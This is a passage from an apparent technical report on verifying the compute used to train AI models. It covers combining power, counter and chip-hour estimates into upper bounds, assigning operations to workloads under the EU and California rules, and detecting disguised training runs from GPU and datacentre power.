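Some of the disagreement came from errors in how the training software calculated utilization. For one 288-GPU job, the software reported 54%, while the counters gave 26%. The software's calculation treated part of the model as four times wider than it was, and correcting this lowered the reported figure to 18%. Excluding the 82 jobs affected by this mistake or a similar one raised the correlation to 0.78. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from such mistakes, but the two figures still differed by more than 10 percentage points for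 16.7% of the remaining jobs.

Averaging over longer periods strengthened the correlation between the counters and the reported utilization. On a training run with 6,144 newer GB200 chips, the correlation was 0.72 from moment to moment and 0.98 across the averages of 174 jobs.

### Weighting separate estimates

A verifier may end up with several estimates of the same total, such as one from the energy balance and one from chip-hours. Epoch AI puts typical utilization at 30–50% for large distributed training runs. Pedersen and colleagues found an average utilization of about 20% in a review of NVIDIA's internal clusters. A chip-hours estimate that assumes 30–50% would be too high for many smaller or less efficient jobs.

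Physicists often have to combine several measurements of one quantity, and their standard method is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to statistical methods in physics, gives the formula for independent measurements:

weight of estimate i = (1 ÷ σᵢ²) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ σ² over all the estimates)

Here σ is the typical error. If two estimates have errors of 20% and 30%, 1 ÷ σ² is 25 and 11.1, so their weights are 69% and 31%. The combined error is 1 ÷ √(25 + 11.1), or 16.6%. Including the second estimate reduces the error by about a sixth, even though it is less accurate than the first.

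This works because independent errors often point in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the errors tend to point in the same direction, there is less to cancel. The correlation ρ measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. For two estimates, the weights and the combined variance become

weight of the first = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

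combined variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The second estimate gets the rest of the weight. The table applies the formulas to errors of 20% and 30%.

| Correlation | Weight of the 20% estimate | Weight of the 30% estimate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 65% | 35% | 14.0% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 16.6% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 23% | 18.7% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 7% | 19.9% |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 20.0% |
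| 0.9 | 164% | −64% | 17.6% |

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.6, the second estimate adds almost nothing. A shared error of 19% would produce this correlation, leaving independent errors of about 6% in the first estimate and 23% in the second. Averaging cannot reduce the shared error, and the second estimate's independent error is too large for averaging to reduce the first's by much.

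The last row follows from the same formula, although it looks odd. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) explains that the best estimate falls outside the two readings when the correlation exceeds σ₁ ÷ σ₂, which is 0.67 here. If the first reading is 4 × 10²⁵ operations and the second is 5 × 10²⁵, a correlation of 0.9 gives a combined estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵. A strongly shared error shifts both readings in the same direction and usually shifts the less precise one further, so the true value is probably beyond the more precise reading, on the side away from the less precise one.

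A verifier should be very reluctant to use such a result. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) notes that the method gives the smallest possible variance only if the errors and their correlation are known. A verifier will usually have to guess the correlation. If it is really 0.6, a verifier who assumes 0 will report an error of 16.6% when the real error is 20.7%. One who assumes 0.9 will report 17.6% when the real error is 26%, which is worse than using the better estimate alone.

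Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, warn against assuming that shared errors are fully correlated. This assumption is not necessarily cautious, because once a weight turns negative, raising some of the correlations makes the reported error smaller. A simple precaution is to use only the better estimate when the formula would give the other a negative weight.

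### Which errors the signals share

Calibration is the most obvious source of shared error. For example, calibrating only on large matrix multiplications makes the estimates from power and memory traffic both too high for a real model. Measuring more chips does not reduce this kind of error. Independent errors of 5% on 16,384 power sensors average out to about 0.04%, but if the energy per operation is 5% wrong for every chip, the total is also 5% wrong.

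A wrong assumption about the workload can bias every method at once. If a verifier believes a job ran in a 16-bit format when it actually ran in 8-bit, they will use too high an energy per operation and too low a peak throughput. The estimates from power, active cycles and chip-hours will all be too low. They may also agree closely, which would make the result look more reliable than it is.

Estimates from chip-hours and from power also both depend on the assumed clock speed, but the resulting errors can cancel. If the chips run more slowly than the verifier assumes, the estimate from chip-hours will be too high. The chips will usually also run at a lower voltage, so each operation will use less energy than assumed, and the estimate from power will be too low. These errors are negatively correlated, like those in the first row of the table, which makes averaging the estimates more effective.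 Miscounting the bytes moved has a similar effect. Too high a count raises an estimate based on memory traffic and lowers one based on the energy balance, which subtracts the energy used to move those bytes.

No published study has measured these correlations for AI chips. An operator and a verifier working together could measure them by running known jobs, recording each method's error on each job, and calculating how the errors correlate. The jobs would have to include different models, formats and clock speeds, because they would not detect a shared error if its cause stayed the same in every job.

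Before averaging, the verifier should also check whether the estimates are compatible. If two independent estimates have errors of 20% and 30%, their difference has a typical error of 36%. A gap of more than twice that suggests that an assumption is wrong, and averaging would hide the problem. The miscounted jobs at NVIDIA were discovered because two figures for the same job disagreed.

### A Bayesian version

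Weighted averaging reduces each signal to one number and one error before combining the signals. A Bayesian estimate starts with a model that predicts all the readings from unknowns such as the number of operations, the number format, the clock speed, the energy per operation and the overhead. The verifier gives each unknown a range of plausible values with probabilities, then works out which combinations are consistent with all the readings. The result is a probability for every possible number of operations.

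Shared errors need no separate treatment in such a model. The energy per operation, for example, appears only once, so any error in it affects every prediction that depends on it, and the verifier doesn't have to guess how the errors are correlated. *VERaiPHY* recommends the more general approach for problems with non-linear relationships, irregular errors or unknown quantities that affect the readings but are not of interest, and compute accounting has all three. The model can also include firm limits, such as the capacity limit on executed operations.

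The advantage is greatest when the unknown is a choice between distinct possibilities. Suppose an A100's matrix units are active for half of all cycles at full clock speed. The chip then performs 156 trillion operations per second if the work is in 16-bit, or 312 trillion if it is in 8-bit. Their average, 234 trillion, is wrong in either case.

A power reading can help to decide between the two formats. With the energy use that Kimpson and colleagues measured for zeros, and 63 to 96 W of overhead, the chip would draw 183–216 W in the 16-bit case and 228–262 W in the 8-bit case. These ranges do not overlap, so the two signals together would identify the format, which neither can do alone. Real data uses more energy than zeros, by an uncertain amount, so in practice the ranges would overlap, and a reading of 240 W would make one format more likely without ruling out the other. The final estimate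 would then depend partly on how likely the verifier thought each format was before seeing the readings.

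## Combining the signals into an upper bound

A best estimate can be too high or too low, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether an operator stayed below a compute threshold. Suppose the estimate is 8 × 10²⁵ operations with a typical error of 30%, and the threshold is 10²⁶. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in five chance that the operator crossed the threshold. To rule out a crossing, a verifier needs an upper bound, which the true total cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold.

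A weighted average of limits and estimates does not provide an upper bound, because it can fall below the true total. For example, if the true total is 90, a valid limit of 100 and a best estimate of 70 average to 85.

### The smallest limit

If every signal gives a valid upper limit, the true total cannot exceed the smallest one. Suppose the limits are 100 units of computation from chip-hours, 80 from power and 300 from memory traffic. The upper bound is then 80. The average of the three limits, 160, is also a valid bound but twice as high, and a weaker memory limit would raise the average further without changing the smallest limit.

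Engineers call this approach set-membership estimation. *The foundations of set theoretic estimation* (Combettes, 1993) describes each piece of information as a set of possible answers and accepts only the answers that belong to every set. The method requires bounds on the measurement errors but not their probabilities. *Adaptive Threshold Selection for Set Membership State Estimation with Quantized Measurements* (2023) traces the method back more than 50 years.

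Economists use the same rule in partial identification, the study of data that narrow a quantity to a range instead of a single value. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) analyses problems in which the range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

The rule is vulnerable to a single bad limit, because one that is far too low will probably be the smallest and so set the bound. The verifier therefore has to make sure that no limit is too low before comparing them.

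### Choosing safe values

The verifier knows most of the quantities in each conversion only within a range. To get a valid upper bound, it must use the end of each range that allows the most operations.

| Quantity | Value to use |
|---|---|
| Measured energy | Highest that the meter's error allows |
| Overhead power | Lowest |
| Energy per operation | Lowest |
| Energy per byte | Lowest |
| Arithmetic intensity | Highest |
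| Peak rate | Fastest possible format and clock speed |

For example, suppose an A100 draws 200 W on 16-bit work. Kimpson and colleagues estimate the overhead to be at least 59.8 W, after allowing for a 5% meter error. Their lowest figure for the energy used by each additional 16-bit operation is 0.76 pJ, the lower confidence limit from their tests on zeros. Dividing the remaining 140.2 W by 0.76 pJ gives at most 184 trillion operations per second, or 59% of the chip's peak.

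Using a calibrated average for the energy per operation would invalidate the bound. In tests of a real model layer, each additional operation used about 2.9 pJ on average. With that average and 80 W of overhead, the same power reading implies 41 trillion operations per second. This might be a good estimate for a similar model, but a job whose operations use less energy could perform over four times as many at the same power. Even an unbiased estimator can't serve as an upper bound, because some of its estimates are too low.

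Kimpson and colleagues avoid averages for the same reason. They use a line fitted to several workloads only as a check, because its slope mixes the energy per operation of different workloads. Their bound requires only that each additional operation use at least the stated minimum energy, so power need not rise linearly with the operation rate.

The minimum energy per operation is hard to establish. Kimpson and colleagues could not lower the chip's voltage. Lowering it by 10% would cut the energy from 0.76 pJ to about 0.62 pJ and raise the limit in the example to 228 trillion operations per second. There may also be no real job that reaches all the extremes in the table at once, in which case the bound is looser than necessary but still valid.

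### Applying the limits in each interval

Summing each signal's limit over the whole period before comparing the limits discards useful timing information. In this example, power and memory traffic limit the same chips differently in the two halves of a period, with each limit expressed as a share of the chips' capacity.

| | Power limit | Memory limit | Smaller limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 30% | 100% | 30% |
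| Second half | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Average over the period | 65% | 60% | 25% |

The smaller of the two totals is 60%. To reach it, the chips would have had to run at full speed in the first half, when power allowed only 30%. Taking the smaller limit in each half and then averaging gives 25%.

The general rule is

sum of the smallest limits in each interval ≤ smallest of the summed limits

The two sides are equal only if the same signal gives the smallest limit in every interval. Otherwise the interval-by-interval bound is lower.

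A power trace can give a tighter upper bound than an energy total once the verifier also applies the chip's peak rate. Suppose an A100 draws 400 W for half the time and 80 W for the other half. Its average power of 240 W allows at most 237 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In the busy half, power would allow 448 trillion, but the chip's peak is 312 trillion. In the quiet half, power allows only 27 trillion. The two halves average 169 trillion, almost 30% below the limit from total energy. The same method works across chips if the verifier has separate readings for each one.

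The records must cover the same intervals. If two meters' clocks disagree by a minute, the verifier may compare a power reading with the wrong traffic reading. Intervals much longer than the disagreement keep the error small, but the bound must still include a margin for the remaining error.

The memory limit is weaker over very short intervals, because a chip can start each one with data already in its on-chip storage. On an H100, the allowance for that data is 1.35 trillion operations, or about 1.4 milliseconds of work at the 16-bit peak. This raises the limit for a one-second interval by only 0.14% of peak capacity, but it makes the limit useless for a one-millisecond interval, because the allowance alone exceeds the work the chip can do in that time.

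### Solving the constraints jointly

Even within one interval, the smallest limit can be higher than necessary, because the power limit ignores the energy spent on moving data, which can be large. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos et al., 2026) reports measurements of up to 248 W of memory power on NVIDIA's H200, whose total power budget is 700 W.

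A verifier can account for this with a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns. In each interval of length T, the unknowns are x, the number of operations, and b, the number of bytes moved. The program finds the largest possible sum of x over all intervals, subject to these constraints in each one:

energy: e × x + m × b + P × T ≤ E

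capacity: x ≤ F × T

memory: x ≤ I × b + A

byte count: lowest count ≤ b ≤ highest count

Here e is the lowest energy per operation, m the lowest energy per byte and P the lowest overhead power. E is the highest energy consistent with the meter reading, F is the peak rate and I is the highest arithmetic intensity. A is the allowance for data already on the chip. If e were also unknown, the product e × x would make the program non-linear. Fixing e at its lowest value keeps the program linear, and the upper bound remains valid because a lower e can only increase the number of operations allowed.

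A higher byte count allows more operations under the memory constraint but leaves less energy for them. Separate limits would have to use the highest possible count for memory and the lowest for energy, while the linear program uses the same count for both.

Suppose an A100 draws 300 W on 16-bit work and moves 1 TB of data per second. With the minimums above, power alone allows 316 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the chip's peak. The memory limit is also above the peak, so the smallest-limit rule gives no bound below it. If moving a byte takes at least 60 pJ, the traffic uses at least 60 W, and the remaining 180.2 W allows at most 237 trillion operations per second, or 76% of the peak.

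The 60 pJ is only an assumption. Published averages for the A100 are close to 100 pJ, but an upper bound has to use the figure for the data that takes the least energy. Olgun and colleagues tested 36 older memory chips and found that switching all the signals on one set of internal connections used 29.4% more power than keeping them constant. The minimum should therefore come from tests with constant data.

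The bound also depends on which data movement the energy per operation includes. *TokenJoule* assigns only 0.37 pJ to each 16-bit operation on zeros that pad out a matrix, about half of the 0.76 pJ used here, probably in part because it counts data movement within the chip separately, at 12.7 pJ per byte for shared memory and 37.7 pJ for the larger cache. Using 0.37 pJ without those terms would raise the energy limit in the example to 487 trillion operations per second, well above the peak. Counting the same data movement twice is a worse mistake, because it can make the bound too low. This can happen if the energy per operation already includes some traffic to main memory and the calculation subtracts the energy for those bytes again.

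A linear program can also have a separate unknown for each kind of work. Suppose a chip moves 1 TB of data per second and has 200 W left for arithmetic. One kind of work uses 0.8 pJ per operation and involves at most 100 operations per byte. Another uses 2 pJ per operation and involves up to 4,000 operations per byte. Separate limits on power and data would combine the lower energy with the higher number of operations per byte, giving an upper bound of 250 trillion operations per second. The linear program lowers this bound to 159 trillion, because the data traffic can support only about 98 trillion of the 0.8 pJ operations and the rest must use 2 pJ each.

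### Statistical error

Limits based on noisy measurements have some chance of being too low. Suppose that chance is 1% for each of three limits. In the worst case, the failures never coincide and their probabilities add up to 3%. All three limits therefore hold with a probability of at least 97%, however their errors are correlated. The probability is slightly higher if the failures are independent and 99% if they always coincide. The smallest limit holds whenever all three do, so its probability of holding is also at least 97%.

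If K limits each fail with probability α, they all hold with probability at least 1 − Kα. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) points out that this guarantee is uninformative when K is large. Interval-by-interval bounds have this problem, since three limits an hour for 90 days make 6,480 limits, and a 1% failure rate for each would guarantee nothing. But many of the errors are shared across intervals. For example, if the assumed minimum energy per operation is wrong, it is wrong in every hour. The verifier can count that possible error once and add a separate margin for the random noise in the total.

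Taking the smallest of several noisy limits also introduces a bias. Suppose three signals have the same true limit of 100, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors of 10%. The smallest estimate will average about 91.5 and will be below 100 seven times out of eight. Chernozhukov and colleagues correct for this by adding a margin to each limit before taking the smallest:

upper bound = smallest of (estimated limit + k × standard error)

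If the errors follow a bell curve, k = 2.33 gives each limit a 1% chance of being too low. Suppose one estimated limit is 60 with a standard error of 15, and another is 70 with a standard error of 3. Adding 2.33 standard errors to each gives 95 and 77. The bound is the smaller of these, 77, which comes from the more precise signal even though the other estimate was lower.

Because of the margins, including a weak signal can raise the bound slightly. A verifier who used only the more precise limit could allow it the full 3% chance of error, which requires a k of only 1.88 and gives a bound of 75.6. Sharing the 3% among three limits raises the bound to 77. Chernozhukov and colleagues reduce this increase with a preliminary step that leaves out limits too high to matter.

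### What contradictions reveal

Simple upper limits cannot contradict each other, because zero operations would satisfy all of them. A contradiction requires something that also sets a minimum, such as the work the operator declared or the energy needed to move the measured bytes.

Suppose an operator declares that an A100 performed 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the meter shows only 150 W. With the minimums above, that power allows at most 119 trillion. The meter may be reading too low, the operator may have declared work that did not run, or one of the verifier's assumptions may be wrong. For example, the work may have run in an 8-bit format, which lowers the minimum to 0.51 pJ per operation and raises the limit to 177 trillion.

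A wrong assumption was the cause in a real case on an Intel processor. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests many hardware counters together against linear constraints. Researchers had assumed that the processor checks a certain cache exactly once each time it looks up a memory address in a table, so cache misses should never outnumber lookups. The counters showed that they sometimes did. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that the processor probably merges some lookups and abandons others after checking the cache. They also warn that loose constraints can miss such contradictions.

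To find the cause, a verifier can calculate how far each assumption would have to change to remove the contradiction. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) calls the smallest sufficient change the falsification point. In the A100 example, the minimum energy per operation would have to fall from 0.76 pJ to 0.60 pJ. A 10% reduction in voltage would explain nearly all of that difference, so the verifier should check the voltage before accusing the operator of false reporting.

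Dropping one of the conflicting pieces of evidence is risky because the limit depends on which one is dropped. The A100's limit is its peak of 312 trillion operations per second if the power reading is dropped, but 119 trillion if the declaration is dropped. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that two researchers who relax a contradictory set of constraints differently can reach conclusions that have no answer in common.

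If the verifier can bound the number of faulty sensors at f, a safer rule is to use the (f + 1)th smallest upper limit. *Towards a theory of granular sets* (2014) describes this rule for sensors that each report a range. With limits of 60, 80 and 100 and at most one fault, the bound is 80. Gasparin and Ramdas's majority vote, which keeps the values that more than half of the limits allow, gives the same answer here. If each limit has a 1% chance of failing, the middle one holds with a probability of at least 98.5%, compared with at least 97% for the smallest.

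The number f must allow for faults with a common cause. An operator who alters a chip's software could falsify its performance counters, memory counters and power readings together. If only one of the three limits is trustworthy and the verifier does not know which, the verifier can safely use only the largest as the bound.

Readings can be consistent even when some of them have been falsified. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) shows that large falsifications conflict with the readings from uncompromised sensors, so an attacker has to keep them small to avoid detection. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa, 2024) applies the same theory to a simulated self-steering boat. Its method never raises a false alarm as long as the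 errors stay within the assumed limits, but wider limits make small faults harder to detect.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) warns that a very narrow range can come from a wrong assumption instead of informative data. If the upper bound is only just above the declared total, the verifier should therefore recheck the assumptions behind the smallest limits before treating the agreement as confirmation.

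## Assigning operations to one workload

Even a perfect count of executed operations is only an upper bound on the compute used by any one training run, because the same chips may also have run experiments, failed runs and finished models that serve users. Without attribution, which means assigning measured operations to a particular workload, that bound can be many times too high.

### How small a share the final training runs are

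Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 computing costs gives an idea of the gap. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute that year. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that it spent $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and development (R&D), which includes training and experiments. OpenAI spread its research costs over several years in its accounts, and the $5 billion depends partly on Epoch AI's guess that this meant two years.

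Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all the final runs together cost about $480 million, which is 9.6% of R&D spending and 7% of the total including inference. A verifier who knew only that total would have an upper bound 14 times the cost of the final runs.

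Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of those costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, with wide error margins.

These are shares of spending, not of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If OpenAI's final runs got twice as many operations per dollar as the rest of its R&D, they performed 17.5% of the R&D operations with 9.6% of the spending. The spending figures are also uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection.

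### Which operations the rules count

A legal threshold applies to a model, so the verifier has to know which jobs count towards that model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider checking a model against the 10²⁵ threshold should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate non-public training data, even data the provider discarded. If a model wrote 100 samples and the provider trained on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. California's SB 53, as Orrick summarizes it, is much less detailed.

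| Operations | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating training data that is not public | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training other models that the developer merged into this one | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Need not count | Not mentioned |
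| Recomputed activations | Need not count | Not mentioned |

These categories don't match what instruments measure. Generating training data is inference, so adding up the work that looks like training does not give a model's legal total. A power reading also includes the recomputation of activations, which made up about a fifth of the executed operations in the training run on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, warns that the boundaries between categories are becoming even less clear as developers train on data from other models and update released models frequently.

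The guidelines also allow a provider's estimate to be wrong by up to 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used as many as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. An outside measurement that differs from the reported figure by less than that margin is not evidence of false reporting.

Sometimes the verifier has to divide a model's operations between two developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines on this are not legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

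### Records of machine use

The simplest evidence for attribution is the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. The log lists which chips each job used and during which hours. If every chip runs one job at a time, the verifier can add up the measured operations of a job's chips during its hours and ignore the rest of the cluster.

Counting only the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, rather than those of all three Llama 3.1 models, lowers the capacity limit from 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the two smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, they needed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations together, and subtracting those operations would lower the limit only to 1.33 × 10²⁶. Excluding the smaller models' chip-hours lowers the limit more because it also removes the capacity they left unused.

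Assigning all of a chip's operations to one workload requires proof that the chip ran nothing else. When two workloads share a chip, its counters and power meter record only the combined total. The verifier can then assign all of the shared chip's operations to the workload for an upper bound, and none of them for a lower bound. If the chips that ran only this workload executed 60 units of computation and the shared chips executed 20, the workload used between 60 and 80 units.

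The operator keeps the scheduler's log, so a dishonest operator can record a training run as something else. A cloud company's billing records are harder for a customer to falsify, but they only identify an account, which may run many jobs or only part of one. Network traffic can be used to check both kinds of record. If machines from two accounts exchange gradients every few seconds, they are probably training the same model.

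### Recognizing training on one GPU

A verifier who doubts the records can try to identify the type of work from measurements. The usual method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new measurements into categories.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, describe a classifier that uses nine readings from NVIDIA's standard management library, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chip, whereas reading detailed performance counters with NVIDIA's profiler can add 1,200–5,300% to the running time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report that the classifier averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguised training, but only 42.6% on the hardest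 kind.

An operator's software could falsify power readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. Each recording lasted five seconds, at 10 million samples a second. They recorded 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three types of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They recorded each combination of model and task, and each non-AI workload, ten times, for a total of 930 traces. Their classifier first separated AI traces from non-AI ones, then separated training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

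Training is recognizable mainly by the optimizer update, the part of each step in which the chip adjusts the model's parameters. The update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training trace contained at least one complete update. A verifier with five-second recordings of a large run could not count on that, because a single step can take longer than five seconds. At the speed Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B, one step took about six seconds.

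They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. They fitted the classifier to three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the left-out disguises and 48–88% under the other. An extra rule based on the dip in power raised that last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

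### Checking for undeclared work

A verifier can also learn what the declared work looks like and investigate anything else, which requires no examples of prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. Other recordings contained training, some of it disguised.

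The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of prohibited training. Most of that evidence comes from recordings Kimpson made while developing the method. On a separate test day, the check ran continuously and found all 188 complete training episodes mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip generated text for only about half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle.

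The method depends heavily on the reference, the recordings that define the declared work. When Kimpson left idle out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice immediately. A less noticeable failure occurred when the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle but those used to learn the declared patterns did not. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Training that runs while the verifier records the reference can also leave the monitor unable to detect training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and test the monitor with known training, including some that closely resembles the declared work.

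An alarm means only that the chip ran something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a run that performed training steps but discarded every update.

### Recognizing training from a building's power

A verifier can also look for training in the power draw of a whole building. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips alternate in unison between computing and exchanging gradients, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm even when its frequency drifts. The method splits the power record into 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly between frames.

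The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs when its alarm was set to go off in 1% of five-minute periods without a large training run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

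All the power traces in this study were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measured data to check their model of inference against. The method also detects a regular schedule rather than training itself. Large batches of inference and the chips' own power controllers can produce a similar rhythm. A training run whose chips don't work in step might not have one.

Detecting a training run also does not show how large it is. In the simulations, the method found every undisguised training run, whether the run made up 90% or 20% of the AI load. The verifier would still need another way to decide how many operations to assign to the run.

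### From one GPU to a cluster

A classifier that is highly accurate on one GPU may not be as accurate on different work, even on the same type of chip. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own H200 recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in 2.4% of windows, but missed one of the disguised training runs completely.

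A cluster adds difficulties that neither study tested. Its chips wait for one another and exchange data, which changes their power draw. A meter on a server with eight GPUs records their combined power, even though the GPUs may be running different jobs. More chips also mean more false alarms. If 16,384 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,900 false alarms an hour.

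Small labelling errors can cause large attribution errors when training is a small part of the work. Suppose a cluster executes 100 units of computation, of which 10 are training, and a classifier mislabels 3% of each kind. It will count 9.7 units of real training and 2.7 of other work as training, for a total of 12.4, which is 24% too high. A verifier who knew the error rates could correct for this. But if the classifier always mistakes a common task, such as prompt reading, for training, the error could be far larger.

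A verifier also has to combine a label with a measure of quantity. The probes in both H200 studies record only changes in current, not its steady level, so they cannot measure total energy. A verifier using them would need a second meter to estimate the number of operations.

### Subtracting verified work

If the verifier cannot measure a workload directly, it can subtract everything else:

upper bound on the workload = upper bound on the total − lower bounds on verified other work

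Suppose the total is 100 ± 10 units and the other work is 70 ± 7. The best estimate for the workload is the difference, 30. But the total could be as high as 110 and the other work as low as 63, so the upper bound on the workload is 47. The margins add when one amount is subtracted from the other, so the full estimate is 30 ± 17.

The problem gets worse as the workload's share of the total shrinks. In the table, the total stays at 100 ± 10 and the figure for the other work may be off by 10%.

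| Verified other work | Difference | Upper bound | Upper bound ÷ difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ± 5 | 50 | 65 | 1.3 |
| 70 ± 7 | 30 | 47 | 1.6 |
| 90 ± 9 | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 95 ± 9.5 | 5 | 24.5 | 4.9 |

OpenAI's final runs made up 7% of its spending. If a workload made up the same share of the total, the upper bound would be 26%, nearly four times the true share. To keep the bound below twice the true share, the verifier would need an error of less than 3.6% in each measurement.

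The bound of 47 is valid only if the margins are firm limits. If ±10 and ±7 are instead standard deviations of independent, normally distributed errors, the difference has a standard deviation of 12.2, and an upper bound with a 1% chance of being too low would be about 58. If one faulty calibration made both figures wrong by the same percentage, up to 10%, the errors would partly cancel and the difference would be 30 ± 3. The verifier would have to show that the percentage error was the same for both figures, and it probably isn't if the two kinds of work use different amounts of energy per operation.

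Power readings give poor lower bounds on the other work. The verifier must assume the highest energy per operation and the highest overhead, the opposite of the safe assumptions for an upper bound. On the A100, the energy per operation for 16-bit matrix multiplication varied by a factor of two, so the lower bound could be half the true number. Across all formats, the bound could be a twenty-fifth of the true number. It is much better to verify what that work was and calculate its operations from that.

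The total and the work subtracted from it must cover the same machines, the same period and the same kinds of operations. For example, the rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out recomputation. If the rule gives 70 units for the other jobs, but they recomputed the whole forward pass, the chips executed about 93 units for them. Subtracting only 70 leaves the upper bound about 23 units higher than necessary, but still valid. Subtracting a job twice, or subtracting work that ran on unmeasured machines, is more serious because it can make the bound too low.

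### Registries and partial re-running

A registry of declared jobs can supply the list of other work. Each entry would give the model, the training data, the machines, the start and end times and the number of tokens. The verifier can check that no two entries include the same machine-hours, and that the chips had enough capacity for the declared work. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing hardware-based and model-based estimates in this way.

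Such comparisons cannot prove that the declared work took place. An operator who wants to hide a training run has a reason to exaggerate its other work, because every operation it declares there reduces the number left unaccounted for. Meta's reported operations for Llama 3.1 405B were 35% of the capacity limit, so a claim nearly three times as large would also have been within the limit.

Partial re-running is a stronger test. During training, developers regularly save the model's parameters as checkpoints. The verifier picks a random stretch of training between two checkpoints, repeats it with the declared data on a trusted computer, and compares the result with the second checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences. The operator must hand over the records, or commit to them in a way that prevents later changes, before learning which stretches the verifier will pick.

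Checking 59 randomly chosen stretches is enough for a useful lower bound. If 5% of all stretches were false, the chance that all 59 would be genuine is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if all 59 pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the declared work is genuine, provided that the stretches are equal in size and false ones always fail. For 70 declared units, the lower bound on genuine work is therefore 66.5. With an upper bound of 110 on the total, the upper bound on the remaining workload falls from 47 to 43.5.

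Testing 299 stretches would raise the lower bound to 69.3 and reduce the remainder to 40.7. Further testing could not bring the remainder below 40, because the rest of the error comes from the total. Testing repeats only a small share of a long training run. In a run of 930,000 steps, the length calculated for Llama 3.1 405B, 59 stretches of 100 steps are 0.6% of the work. Re-running can also narrow the range of energy per operation, which tightens the bound on the total.

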